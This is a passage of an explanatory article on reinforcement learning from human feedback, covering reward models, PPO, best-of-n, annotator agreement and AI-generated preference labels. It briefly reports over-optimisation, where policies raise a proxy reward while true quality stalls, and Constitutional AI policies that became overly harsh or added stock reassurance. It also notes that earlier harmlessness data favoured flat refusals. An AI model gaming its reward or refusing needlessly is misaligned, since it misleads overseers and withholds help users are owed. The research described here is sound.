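# Improving reinforcement learning from human feedback: data quality, training cost and safety

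## How a language model is trained on preferences

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of which of two answers is better. A language model is a neural network that gives a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Developers first pretrain it to predict the text in a very large corpus. The pretrained model continues text plausibly, but it may still answer questions unhelpfully or invent facts. In RLHF, developers then fine-tune the model on answers that people have written. Next, they collect comparisons between the model's own answers and train a second network, the reward model, to predict which answer people will prefer. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its answers earn higher scores from the reward model, with a penalty for moving far from the fine-tuned model. In reinforcement learning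 terms, the language model being trained is the policy, a probability distribution over answers to a prompt.

Preference training began with Atari games and simulated robots. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained agents by showing people pairs of video clips, one or two seconds long, and asking which they preferred. About an hour of such judgments was enough to teach a backflip, for which nobody had a ready-made reward formula. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) applied the method to summaries of Reddit posts in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) extended it to the general range of requests from OpenAI's customers. Labelers preferred the answers of their 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of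 the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. In 2026, preference training is used alongside training on verifiable rewards, where a program computes the reward by checking an answer, for instance with a unit test or against a known solution. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) count this among the recent extensions of RLHF in their survey, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They also observe that safety, politeness, tone and creativity are hard to pin down as a single correct response. Asking people to compare responses is still an obvious way to judge such qualities.

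### Demonstrations, then comparisons

The first stage is supervised fine-tuning. For InstructGPT, about 40 contractors wrote example answers, and the developers trained GPT-3 to reproduce them, using a dataset of about 13,000 prompts. One copy of the resulting network becomes the policy, which later training will change. Another copy stays frozen as the reference model, and developers measure how far the policy has moved from it.

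Imitating human-written text teaches a model only so much about quality. Training maximises the probability of that text, and Stiennon and colleagues point out that this objective does not distinguish important errors, such as making up a fact, from trivial ones, such as choosing a different synonym. Good demonstrations are also hard to write, and Liu and colleagues note that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one.

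The second stage collects preference pairs, each consisting of two answers to one prompt and a label marking the preferred one. The survey gives an example from PRISM, a public dataset of human feedback on the answers of many models. A user asked who the South African president is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". The other named Cyril Ramaphosa, and added that political positions change and that the user should check a recent source. The annotator preferred the second answer. The label records only that choice, not the reason for it. The second answer is more accurate, but it is also longer and more cautious, and a network trained on this pair alone gets no information about which of these differences led to the preference.

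Ouyang and colleagues sped up data collection by having labelers rank four to nine answers at a time. A ranking of four yields 6 pairs and a ranking of nine yields 36, so their reward-model dataset of 33,000 prompts contained far more pairs than prompts. Pairs from the same ranking overlap heavily, and when the researchers shuffled all the pairs as if they were independent, the reward model overfitted within a single pass over the data. They fixed this by processing all the pairs from a prompt in one training step.

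### From choices to scores

A reward model must turn these choices into a number for any answer, including answers that no labeler has seen. The usual bridge is the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that every answer has a hidden score r and that the chance of preferring one answer depends only on the difference between two scores:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

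Here σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)). Two responses with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred. If the scores differ by 1, the higher-scoring response has a 1 / (1 + 0.37), or 73%, chance of being preferred, and a difference of 2 raises this to 88%. Christiano and colleagues compare this with Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings is used to estimate the chance that one beats the other.

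The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding 10 to every score changes no prediction, and a score has no meaning by itself. Developers therefore choose the zero point by convention. For InstructGPT, they shifted the scores so that the labelers' demonstrations averaged 0. As the gap between two scores grows, the predicted chance that a rater picks the lower-scored response approaches zero, but real people misclick and misread at some steady rate however obvious the comparison is. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming a 10% chance that the rater answers at random.

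To build the reward model, developers usually take the fine-tuned language model, remove its last layer (the one that produces token probabilities) and put in its place a layer that outputs a single number. They then train the network to minimise the following loss, averaged over the preference pairs:

loss = −log σ(r(preferred answer) − r(rejected answer))

If the network scores the preferred answer higher by 1, the loss is 0.31. If it scores the two answers equally, the loss is 0.69, and if it scores the preferred answer lower by 1, the loss is 1.31. Pairs that the network orders wrongly therefore have the most influence on each training step. The method is logistic regression on features from a very large neural network. The reward model need not be the same size as the policy. Ouyang and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter reward model throughout, even for their 175-billion-parameter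 policy, partly because training larger reward models could be unstable.

The output of this network is a proxy reward. The policy is trained to raise it, and it stands in for the judgments people would make if they read every answer with care. Measuring the gap between the two takes a great many fresh human labels. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided collecting these by using a 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of human labellers. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. The large model's score, called the gold reward, is more trusted than the proxy. The policy does not train on it, and researchers can check the proxy against it at any point. This lets them watch for over-optimisation, in which the proxy reward keeps rising while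 true quality stalls or falls. The gold reward is still only a model of human judgment, so such an experiment measures how well the proxy stands in for another network rather than for people.

### The penalised objective

The third stage trains the policy. Simply maximising the score would invite trouble, because the reward model learned from a limited sample of answers and its scores for very different text may mean little. The standard objective therefore subtracts a penalty:

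maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

In this formula, x is a prompt, y is an answer that the policy π writes to it, π_ref is the reference model, and E is an average over prompts and answers. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) over answers from the policy. It is 0 when the policy and the reference model assign the same probabilities, and it grows as the policy gives more probability to answers that the reference model rarely gives. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. The coefficient β is the amount of reward subtracted for each nat. According to Stiennon and colleagues, the penalty keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer and keeps its output close to the text that the reward model was trained on.

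This problem has an exact solution, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, turned into a way of training on preference pairs with no separate reward model:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

The best policy, π*, gives each answer a probability equal to the reference model's probability multiplied by exp(reward/β) and divided by a constant Z(x), which makes the probabilities add up to 1. This policy is the best because the objective for each prompt can be written as β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*). The first term does not depend on the policy π, and the second reaches its maximum, zero, exactly when π equals π*.

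A prompt with only two possible answers shows what β does. Suppose the reference model gives each answer a probability of one half, and the reward is 1 for the better answer and 0 for the worse.

- At β = 1 the weights are 0.5 × e = 1.36 and 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. The better answer gets 1.36 / 1.86, or 73%, at a KL divergence of 0.11 nats.
- At β = 0.5 the better answer's weight rises to 0.5 × e² = 3.69. It gets 88%, at 0.33 nats.

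The 73% matches the Bradley–Terry figure because, with equal starting odds and β = 1, the optimal policy gives the better answer exactly as often as people would choose it over the other. Always giving the better answer would incur a penalty of log 2 = 0.69 nats for departing from the reference model. At β = 1, this would reduce the objective to 1 − 0.69 = 0.31, compared with 0.62 for the optimal policy and 0.50 for the unchanged reference model.

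The exponential is steeper when β is smaller. Suppose the reference model gives an answer once in a million times, and that answer scores 1 higher than every alternative. At β = 0.1, its odds rise by a factor of e¹⁰, about 22,000, and the optimal policy gives it roughly 2% of the time. If it scores 2 higher, the factor is e²⁰ and the policy gives almost no other answer. The increase is the same whether the answer deserves its score or the reward model has made a mistake.

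### Proximal policy optimisation

The formula for the optimum does not give developers a model that samples from it. Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer to the prompt, which would take far too much computation. Because text consists of discrete tokens, developers also cannot simply differentiate the objective through the sampled answer. Instead, they get closer to the optimum by trial and error, and most early large-scale systems did this with proximal policy optimisation (PPO).

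In each round, the policy writes answers to a batch of prompts. The reward model scores each finished answer, and the training program subtracts the KL penalty token by token. Another network, the value function, estimates how much reward to expect given the text so far. A token's advantage is an estimate of how much the reward exceeded this expectation. The update then makes tokens with a positive advantage more probable and tokens with a negative advantage less probable.

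The danger lies in taking too large a step, since the answers came from the policy as it was before the update and are poor evidence about a policy that behaves quite differently. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) deals with this through the ratio between a token's probability under the new policy and its probability under the old one. For each token the algorithm maximises

min(ratio × advantage, clip(ratio, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × advantage)

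where "clip" holds the ratio inside the stated range. With ε at 0.2, say, a token with a positive advantage earns no further credit once its probability has risen by 20%, so the update has no incentive to push it further. The minimum matters when the ratio has drifted the wrong way. In that case the unclipped term applies, and the update can still correct the error. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) describes the clipping as an approximation to a trust region, a hard limit on how much the policy may change in one step, without the second-order computation that an earlier method needed.

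Clipping and the KL penalty are easy to confuse. As Gao and colleagues explain, PPO limits how far the policy moves from a recent version of itself, which controls the speed of change. Many small updates can still add up to a large change, so the KL penalty penalizes the total distance from the reference model. Developers can also repeat the process later by collecting new comparisons on the improved policy's answers, fitting a new reward model and resuming training. Most of the comparisons for InstructGPT, however, came from the supervised models.

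### Best-of-n sampling

A reward model can also improve answers without any further training of the policy. In best-of-n sampling, the reference model writes n answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user receives the highest-scoring one. This moves computation from training to use, since every prompt now needs n answers. The selected answers follow a new distribution, and researchers long calculated its KL divergence from the reference model as log n − (n − 1)/n. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that this formula is an upper bound and can be far above the true value.

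Their counterexample is the two-answer prompt from above, with equal odds and rewards of 1 and 0. Best-of-n gives the worse answer only if all n samples are the worse one, which happens with probability 1/2ⁿ. The true divergence can never exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit:

| n | Bound, log n − (n − 1)/n | True KL, two-answer prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 nats | 0.46 nats |
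| 16 | 1.84 nats | 0.69 nats |
| 256 | 4.55 nats | 0.69 nats |

The bound on divergence is close to the true value when every possible answer is improbable and n is small enough that the same answer is unlikely to appear twice. Long free-form text often meets these conditions, unlike answers to a yes-or-no question. Beirami and colleagues also show that a best-of-n answer beats a single answer from the reference model at most n/(n + 1) of the time, as measured by the same reward. This limit is 80% for n = 4 and already 94% for n = 16, so most of the possible gain in win rate comes at small n. The bound on divergence grows only with the logarithm of n, so reaching a large divergence requires a very large n. Gao and colleagues went up to n = 60,000 to reach about 10 nats.

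### Where errors and costs enter

Problems can arise from the labels, the learned score and the optimisation. InstructGPT's labelers agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons, so a second person would have given the opposite label for roughly a quarter of the pairs. Each label also takes a person's time. The reward model extends these judgments to answers that nobody has compared, and training depends more on this extrapolation the further the policy moves. Optimisation, whether by PPO or best-of-n, favours the answers with the highest scores, including those the reward model overestimates. PPO is also the most computationally demanding part of the process. It uses a policy, a reference model, a reward model and a value function, which were all the same size in Stiennon and colleagues' experiments, and the policy has to generate new answers in every round.

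## What human comparisons measure and how to collect better ones

A preference label depends on the instructions and the form of the question as well as on the two answers. NVIDIA has published preference data along with its annotators' guidelines, and *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) describes the task. An annotator reads a prompt and two answers, then rates each answer on a five-point scale for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The annotator next picks one of six options, from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better", and writes down the reason. A seventh option, that neither response is valid, is for pairs where picking a winner would be pointless. In one example from the guidelines, the prompt asks what time it is in Singapore when it is 1 pm in San Francisco, and the answers are 8 pm and 10 pm. Both are wrong,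 because the right answer is 4 or 5 am the next day.

The guidelines settle many questions that might look like matters of taste. Annotators should rank instruction-following first, then correctness, then formatting, then clarity, and prefer the shorter answer if two tie on all four. For the successor dataset, *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) also had annotators weigh errors by their effect rather than their number. If a user asks who won Euro 2024, an answer that names Spain but gets the date and city wrong beats one that names England and gets both right. A reward model trained on these labels learns NVIDIA's order of priorities along with the annotators' judgments.

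Interfaces differ too. Arena, a public site for comparing models, offers a tie button. NVIDIA left out this option when collecting HelpSteer2-Preference so that annotators would look harder for differences, but 22% of the pairs still averaged out to no preference because annotators disagreed. In his online textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Nathan Lambert notes that nobody has studied closely how small interface changes affect the answers.

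### Ratings, strength and reasons

Comparisons pick up differences that ratings miss. In HelpSteer2-Preference, the strength of preference correlated at 0.90 with the gap between the two helpfulness ratings, but when both answers had the same rating, annotators still consistently favoured one of them in 45.5% of cases. Ratings are also useful for training reward models. Wang and colleagues tested reward models on RewardBench, which checks whether a model gives the better of two answers a higher score. A model trained on helpfulness ratings reached 93.0%, and one trained only on which answer won reached 91.5%.

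Weighting comparisons by strength, so that a "much better" pair counted three times as much as a "slightly better" one, raised accuracy from 91.5% to 92.7%. Using the strength as a margin by which the two scores should differ brought no gain. Training the ratings model further on weighted comparisons gave 93.7%. Written reasons let a developer check why someone chose an answer, but they did not improve accuracy in this test. A model trained to write out an annotator's reasons and name the winner reached 88.1%, against 90.0% for one trained to name only the winner.

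Strength ratings also vary between labelling vendors. In HelpSteer3-Preference, annotators from Scale AI mostly gave clear preferences for one answer, while those from Translated mostly gave ratings near "no preference". Wang and colleagues suggest that the vendors may have trained annotators differently, or that Translated's prompts may have been easier and the answers closer in quality. A developer who pools the two sets therefore cannot assume that "much better" means the same thing in both.

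### What 73% agreement implies

Turning the 73% agreement among InstructGPT's labelers in 2022 into an accuracy takes two assumptions: that every pair has one right label, and that annotators make their mistakes independently. If each annotator is right with probability p, two of them agree when both are right or both are wrong:

p² + (1 − p)² = 0.73

This gives p = 0.84. A majority of three is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

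p³ + 3p²(1 − p) = 0.93

With five annotators the figure is 97%.

The first equation has a second solution, p = 0.16, so annotators who were wrong 84% of the time would agree with one another exactly as often. That is far-fetched for a whole dataset, but much less so for a class of questions on which most people share a misconception. Establishing that annotators are right therefore takes evidence other than their agreement.

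Shared mistakes also violate the second assumption. Suppose that on one pair in ten, everyone picks the worse answer because it is longer and sounds more confident. Annotators agree completely on those pairs, so an overall agreement rate of 73% requires only 70% agreement on the rest, where each person is right 82% of the time. A majority of three is then right on 82% of all pairs rather than 93%, and adding more annotators cannot raise that above 90%.

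Annotators can also disagree without anyone making a mistake, because there may be no single right label. If 84% of people really prefer one answer in every pair and 16% prefer the other, two annotators will again agree 73% of the time, and a majority vote will record the taste of the larger group. To tell this case from the first, a developer has to ask the same person twice. People will repeat their own earlier label only 73% of the time if disagreement comes from independent slips, but nearly always if it comes from settled differences in taste.

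### Agreement before and after filtering

NVIDIA's agreement figures are not comparable with InstructGPT's 73%, although they look much better, because they were calculated after heavy filtering and use a different measure, Cohen's kappa. Kappa is 0 when annotators agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. NVIDIA's version penalises each disagreement by the square of the distance between the two ratings.

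Three to five annotators labelled each pair in HelpSteer2-Preference, and the raw kappa was 0.489. Wang and colleagues then kept the three most similar labels for each pair and dropped the pair if those labels spanned more than two points. For example, if the labels were −3, −1, 2 and 3, the three most similar would be −1, 2 and 3, which span four points, so the pair would be dropped. This step removed 10% of the pairs and raised kappa to 0.843. Removing pairs whose average label rounded to zero raised it to 0.878 and left 7,118 pairs.

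The procedure causes much of that rise. If five people each chose between two options by tossing a coin, at least three would still agree, so keeping the three most similar labels would produce perfect agreement from noise. A six-point scale and a limit on the spread weaken this effect but don't remove it. The raw 0.489 is therefore a better measure of how well one person's label predicts another's.

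HelpSteer3-Preference applies similar filters to a larger and more specialised collection of 40,476 pairs, labelled by more than 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions. Annotators needed a relevant degree to label science questions, experience in software engineering to label code, and fluency in any other language they labelled. Kappa after filtering was 0.890 overall, 0.896 for general questions, 0.894 for science and 0.897 for code. We cannot tell from these figures whether specialists are more reliable, because the tasks differ and the filter removed the worst disagreements. The filter also removes pairs on which people hold firm and opposite views.

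### Whether the answers are preferences at all

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that developers should ask whether labels reflect preferences before deciding how to combine them. They draw on survey research going back to 1964, when the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people who answered the same political question months apart gave almost unrelated answers. People often reply to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Ghafouri and colleagues sort annotators' responses into four kinds, illustrated here by one person's scores, out of 100, for the same answer on different occasions in PRISM:

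| Kind of response | What lies behind it | Example | Proposed handling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No preference | A greeting in reply to "Hello": 10, 50 and 100 | Exclude or give less weight |
| Constructed preference | A judgment put together on the spot from whatever stands out | A neutral reply on whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87 and 54 | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
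| Measurement artifact | A misread task or a faulty instrument | A reply that only repeats the prompt: 47 and 1 | Fix the task or screen annotators |
| Genuine preference | A real attitude, perhaps not yet settled | A reply agreeing with a claim about people who lead insurrections: 63 and 85 | Use for training, and represent differences between people |

They propose four tests of consistency. Annotators can judge the same item at different times, the same content in different words, the same two answers in reversed order, or different items that touch on the same value. An annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" and one who always takes it to mean "emotionally supportive" will both pass all four tests. Finding such differences in interpretation takes interviews or statistical comparisons between groups.

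PRISM contains some accidental repeats, which can be used to test whether people's ratings are consistent over time. Ghafouri and colleagues found 683 cases in which one person had rated answers to near-identical prompts, and counted 136 of them (19.9%) as inconsistent because the scores differed by at least 15 points. In many of these cases the model's answers also differed, which can justify different scores. Requiring identical answers left 65 cases, and requiring the same model left 44. In a robustness check in the appendix, they counted 43,933 pairs at the same similarity threshold and found 54.9% inconsistent, so the paper does not establish a single rate for PRISM.

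The researchers classified 25 of the 44 remaining cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as measurement artifacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference. These counts cover only the inconsistent cases, not all labels. The classification depends on the researchers' view of whether anyone could plausibly hold a preference about the content. They classified all 18 greetings, thank-yous and similar exchanges as non-attitudes, which is close to how they defined the category.

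To study changes of wording, they used *PluriHarms*, a dataset from Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) in which US-based annotators rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. The researchers judged that three pairs of prompts made the same request in different words, but 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. The rate ranged from 5% for innocuous questions about Goldman Sachs executives to 24% for requests for steps to override a reactor's boron controls. One person rated the first reactor prompt 100 and the reworded version 0. Annotators as a group also rated the first version 15 points higher than the second, so many may not have read the two as the same request. In four other pairs, the researchers judged one prompt clearly worse, but 7.9% of responses rated the milder prompt more harmful by over 15 points.

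### What filtering inconsistent annotators changes

Annotators in PluriHarms never rated the same prompt twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues needed another measure of consistency to study its effect on combined labels. They divided the variance of a person's ratings within one theme, such as self-harm, by the average variance of random groups of that person's ratings. A ratio near 1 means that the person's ratings vary as much within a theme as across random prompts, but most annotators had ratios below 1.

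Annotators with a ratio below the median rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful, on average, than those above it. This number is the gap between the two halves, although the abstract presents it as the shift in mean ratings from filtering. If both halves rated the same number of prompts, dropping the less consistent half would raise the overall mean by about 6.6 points, half the gap.

The paper's other main result is that filtering out the inconsistent annotators flips the majority verdict, harmful or not, for 18.6% of prompts. In the appendix's simulated panels of five, those drawn from the consistent half of annotators changed the verdict on 17 prompts, and those drawn from the inconsistent half changed it on 11. The 18.6% could be the 17 prompts out of about 91, or both counts combined out of about 150. If the total is 150, filtering alone flips about 11%. Some of these flips would probably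 occur with any smaller pool, since prompts near the cut-off of 50 can easily change sides.

Neither result shows that the filtered labels are closer to the truth. A theme contains both mild and severe prompts, so a careful annotator who separates them can get a higher ratio than one who rates the whole theme at 90. An annotator can also be consistent but wrong. Choosing between the two sets of labels requires outside evidence, such as expert review or tests of reward models trained on each set, using a standard that both sides trust. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering improves reward models.

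Inattention could account for a large part of the inconsistencies, but it doesn't explain all of them. The researchers report that the inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks, and that they vary with wording and content.

### Disagreement as a difference in values

Researchers in pluralistic alignment interpret persistent disagreement as a sign that people want different things, which a single reward hides. Suppose 60% of users firmly prefer a blunt answer and 40% firmly prefer a gentle one. The Bradley–Terry model fits a score difference of log(0.6/0.4) = 0.41, the same difference it would fit if every user were nearly indifferent. If the starting policy gives both answers equally often and the KL coefficient is 0.1, the optimal policy gives the blunt answer 98% of the time, so the 40% of users who prefer a gentle answer get one only 2% of the time.

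A distributional reward model predicts a range of scores for each answer, so a developer can distinguish an answer that divides people from one that everybody finds mediocre. They might then avoid answers that a large minority would score very low. A group-specific or personalised reward model also takes information about the user as input, so it can favour blunt answers for some people and gentle ones for others. PRISM suits this work because it records the demographics of its 1,500 participants from 75 countries.

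*PluriHarms* supports personalisation because methods adapted to individual annotators predicted harm ratings significantly better than methods that aimed at a consensus. However, the annotators rated prompts rather than model answers, and all of them were in the United States. The better predictions show that some differences between people are stable, but these differences can include habits in using the scale. If someone habitually gives high ratings, a personalised model would learn that habit as if it were a value. Ghafouri and colleagues make a related point about people who understand "helpful" differently. A clearer question would fix that problem, while personalising the reward would only preserve the confusion.

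Both readings are probably right about some of the data. Averaging makes sense for slips on factual questions, but it does harm when it erases a settled minority view. One label per person per item cannot distinguish slips from settled views, so some repeated labels from the same people are worth collecting whichever reading fits more of the data.

### Dividing a labelling budget

Clearer guidelines are the cheapest improvement because a developer writes them only once. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend replacing abstract words such as "helpful" with narrower criteria and examples, and adding an "unsure" option, which NVIDIA's forced choice doesn't allow. But guidelines can raise agreement just by making everyone apply the developer's rule, so a higher agreement rate is weak evidence of better judgment.

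Repeating items adds little to the cost of labelling. In Ghafouri and colleagues' example, 10,000 labels cost $5,000 and repeating 5% of them adds $250. To catch annotators who answer at random, they advise giving each annotator 15 to 20 repeats, with at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat. Adding reworded items, to find questions whose answers depend on phrasing, raises the extra cost to 15–25%. A full study, with interviews and retests after a week or two, adds 50% or more. Careful recruitment cannot replace these checks, because age, education, politics and other traits predicted almost none of the inconsistency in PluriHarms.

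Specialists cost more, and Lambert reports that developers have to book labelling for mathematics and code weeks ahead. The statistical literature that Liu and colleagues survey includes a model that can be used to judge the price. Each annotator has a reliability k and prefers A to B with probability σ(k · (r(A) − r(B))), so an annotator with k = 0 is guessing. The information in a label on a close pair grows with k², so an annotator with twice the reliability is worth up to four times the pay. Reward models trained on HelpSteer3-Preference beat the best earlier results on two benchmarks by about 10 percentage points, but the gain cannot be credited to specialists alone, because the dataset was also over four times the size of its predecessor and far more varied.

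Whether to buy more labels per pair or more pairs depends on what a new pair costs. Suppose a developer can pay for 30,000 labels and annotators are independently right 84% of the time. One option is 30,000 pairs with one label each. The other is 10,000 pairs with three labels each, for which the majority is right 93% of the time. As a rule of thumb, the value of a noisy label is proportional to the square of the difference between its chances of being right and wrong:

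- One label per pair: (0.84 − 0.16)² ≈ 0.46, equivalent to about 13,800 perfect labels.
- Three labels per pair: (0.93 − 0.07)² ≈ 0.74, equivalent to about 7,400 perfect labels.

On these assumptions, labelling each pair once is better unless obtaining a new pair costs more than about 2.3 times as much as labelling it. A new pair usually costs much less than that when the prompt comes from existing conversation logs and a model writes the answers.

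NVIDIA's results suggest the opposite. The first HelpSteer dataset had 10,000 prompts with four answers each, and one annotator rated each answer. HelpSteer2 had two answers per prompt, each rated by three to five annotators. Wang and colleagues report that 70-billion-parameter reward models trained on HelpSteer scored below 60% on RewardBench's hard chat questions, where guessing would give 50%, while those trained on HelpSteer2 scored above 80%. Models trained on HH-RLHF, an older Anthropic dataset with over 160,000 pairs, also scored below 60%. The datasets also differed in their prompts, answers and quality controls, so this comparison does not isolate the value of extra labels, but it does show that a large number of pairs cannot make up for every other weakness. A sensible compromise is to label most pairs once and a random sample several times, which keeps the breadth and still measures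 disagreement.

Developers can also choose which pairs to label. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the information in a label is proportional to P(1 − P), where P is the chance that A wins. This product is 0.25 for an even pair, 0.09 when P is 90% and 0.01 when P is 99%, so methods in Liu and colleagues' survey favour close pairs whose answers differ in many features. The formula assumes that people split evenly because the two answers have similar scores. If they split evenly because they have no preference, developers who follow the formula pay for labels that don't reflect real preferences. Other methods choose annotators as well, but many assume that a person is equally reliable on every subject. In PluriHarms, inconsistency varied over four times as much between themes as between people (a variance of 0.036 against 0.008), which is a reason to match annotators to subjects.

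Spending the whole budget at once is also risky, because labels are most useful when they compare answers from the model being trained or a closely related one. Llama 2's developers collected their labels in 14 stages. Lambert describes a typical contract as six weeks of weekly batches, with more of the early batches thrown out for poor quality. He says a smaller contract costs about $500,000.

Outsiders can rarely check how developers make these choices. Default contract terms often forbid releasing the data. According to Lambert, as of 2026 no open model has come with both its complete human preference data and the methods used to collect it. The ratio of human to AI labels used for the latest models is also unknown.

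## Labels from AI models, and choosing which comparisons to keep

Developers can also ask a language model which of two answers is better. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, estimated that such a label costs less than a tenth as much as one from a person. Liu and colleagues' survey describes this statistically as replacing the probability that a person prefers A to B with the probability that a model does. The saving is worthwhile only if the two probabilities are close, or differ in ways that do little damage. The same models can check existing labels, which matters because public collections now hold tens of millions of preference pairs of very uneven quality.

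### How a model labels a pair

The judging prompt in Lee and colleagues' experiments contains, in order, instructions, the conversation or document, the two answers numbered 1 and 2, and a closing phrase such as "Preferred Response=". The labelling program takes the probabilities that the model gives to "1" and "2" as the next token and rescales them to add up to 1. If the results are 0.6 and 0.4, the pair gets those values as a soft label, and the reward model learns to predict a 60% preference for answer 1, which corresponds to a score difference of 0.41. Training on a hard label of 1 and 0 would push the difference up without limit.

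The order of the answers can affect the judge's scores, and Lee and colleagues found this especially common in smaller models. They ran every pair twice, swapping the answers the second time, and averaged the results. If answer A gets 0.8 when it comes first and 0.4 when it comes second, its label is 0.6. If a judge gives 0.9 to whichever answer comes first, the label is 0.5, which correctly records no preference. Showing each pair once, in random order, halves the number of judge runs and stops the bias from favouring one side across the dataset, but the bias remains in each label as noise.

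Lee and colleagues also had the judge write its reasoning, then added that reasoning to the prompt before reading the probabilities. This consistently raised agreement with human labels, while detailed instructions and worked examples helped only on some tasks. Developers can also sample several verdicts and take a vote. Voting with a single model mostly removes its random errors, but its systematic errors recur every time, like mistakes that human annotators share. Some developers therefore pool votes from different models.

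### Judging by written principles

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) introduced the method in *Constitutional AI*. They kept human labels for helpfulness but replaced those for harmlessness with labels from an AI model. Their "constitution" was a set of 16 written principles, one of which was to choose the response that a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would be more likely to give.

In the first stage, a helpful model answered provocative prompts, then criticised and rewrote each answer four times, each time following a randomly chosen principle. The researchers fine-tuned a pretrained model on the rewritten answers and ordinary helpful ones. In the second stage, this fine-tuned model wrote two answers to each provocative prompt, and another model picked the less harmful one according to a random principle. The researchers then trained one reward model on the resulting 182,831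 AI comparisons and 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness. Varying the principle made the reward model's scores more robust than using the same principle throughout.

When the labeling model wrote out its reasoning first, it usually named the winner there, so the probabilities that followed were close to 0 or 1 even for doubtful pairs. Bai and colleagues limited these probabilities to between 40% and 60%. To match a target of 99%, the reward model needs a score difference of 4.6, compared with only 0.41 for a target of 60%. Without the limit, the policy learned to give more extreme responses.

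Crowdworkers judged the resulting policies more harmless than those trained on human harmlessness labels. But this comparison favours the AI labels, because the standard for a good answer had changed. The people who labelled the earlier training data chose the more harmless answer, which was often a flat refusal. The people who judged the final policies had instructions to prefer answers that engaged with the question and explained the harm, so part of the difference may come from the instructions rather than from who did the labelling. Longer training also produced over-optimisation. Some policies became too harsh, and others added stock reassurance such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most answers to provocative prompts.

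Lee and colleagues made a more direct comparison by training one reward model on human labels and another on AI labels for the same datasets. On summaries, human evaluators preferred the policy trained with AI labels to the supervised model 71% of the time, compared with 73% for the policy trained with human labels. On helpful dialogue, the figures were 63% and 64%. When evaluators compared the two policies directly, they showed no statistically significant preference. On a test of harmlessness, 88% of the AI-label policy's answers were harmless, compared with 76% for the human-label policy and 64% for the supervised model.

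The judge was much larger than the policy, so the reward model could have passed on some of the judge's extra ability. But a judge the same size as the policy still gave a 68% win rate on summaries. Lee and colleagues also tried using this smaller judge directly, without a reward model. The judge scored each answer from 1 to 10, and the reward was the average of the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gave each one. Evaluators preferred the resulting policy 60% of the time over the one trained with the same-size judge and a reward model. One possible reason is that a reward model trained on early answers becomes less reliable as the policy's answers change.

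These tasks were fairly easy for a judge. To measure how well AI labels for summaries agreed with human ones, Lee and colleagues used only pairs on which the human annotators had been highly confident. Agreement is easier on such pairs, so we can infer little from the result about close ones.

### Where AI judges go wrong

GPT-4's labels are less consistent, and match human labels less often, when a reward model gives the two answers similar scores. Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, asked GPT-4 to judge 512 pairs from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset 12 times each, and sorted the pairs by the difference between a reward model's scores for the two answers. In the fifth of pairs with the largest differences, GPT-4 gave the same verdict all 12 times for more than half of the pairs and matched the human label 83% of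 the time. In the fifth with the smallest differences, its verdicts were unanimous for fewer than 40% of pairs, and it matched the human label less than half the time, which is no better than chance. The experiment does not show whether GPT-4 or the original annotators were wrong.

A judge also has to know the subject, because reasoning can check a calculation but cannot supply a fact that the model never learned. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) collects results on JudgeBench, a set of answer pairs from difficult tasks. GPT-4o picked the right answer 75.0% of the time in mathematics but only 50.6% of the time on knowledge questions. OpenAI's o3-mini, which reasons at length before answering, scored 87.5% and 67.5%. Both models are now old, so the gap between subjects is more informative than the exact scores.

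Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, found another weakness when they examined 100 pairs on which GPT-4o and a committee of six reward models disagreed about whether the label was reliable. The two answers in a pair were usually of similar quality. In some pairs, both answers recommended something harmful. GPT-4o still had to favour one of them, and it endorsed the existing label about half the time. A developer who relies on a single verdict therefore keeps many such pairs, although neither answer is suitable for training.

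Since judges are weaker on some pairs than others, a developer can send those pairs to people. Miranda and colleagues' *Hybrid Preferences* takes this approach, routing each pair to either a person or a model. Suppose a model is right on 95% of the easy pairs, which make up 80% of a dataset, and on 60% of the hard ones, while people are right on 84% of both:

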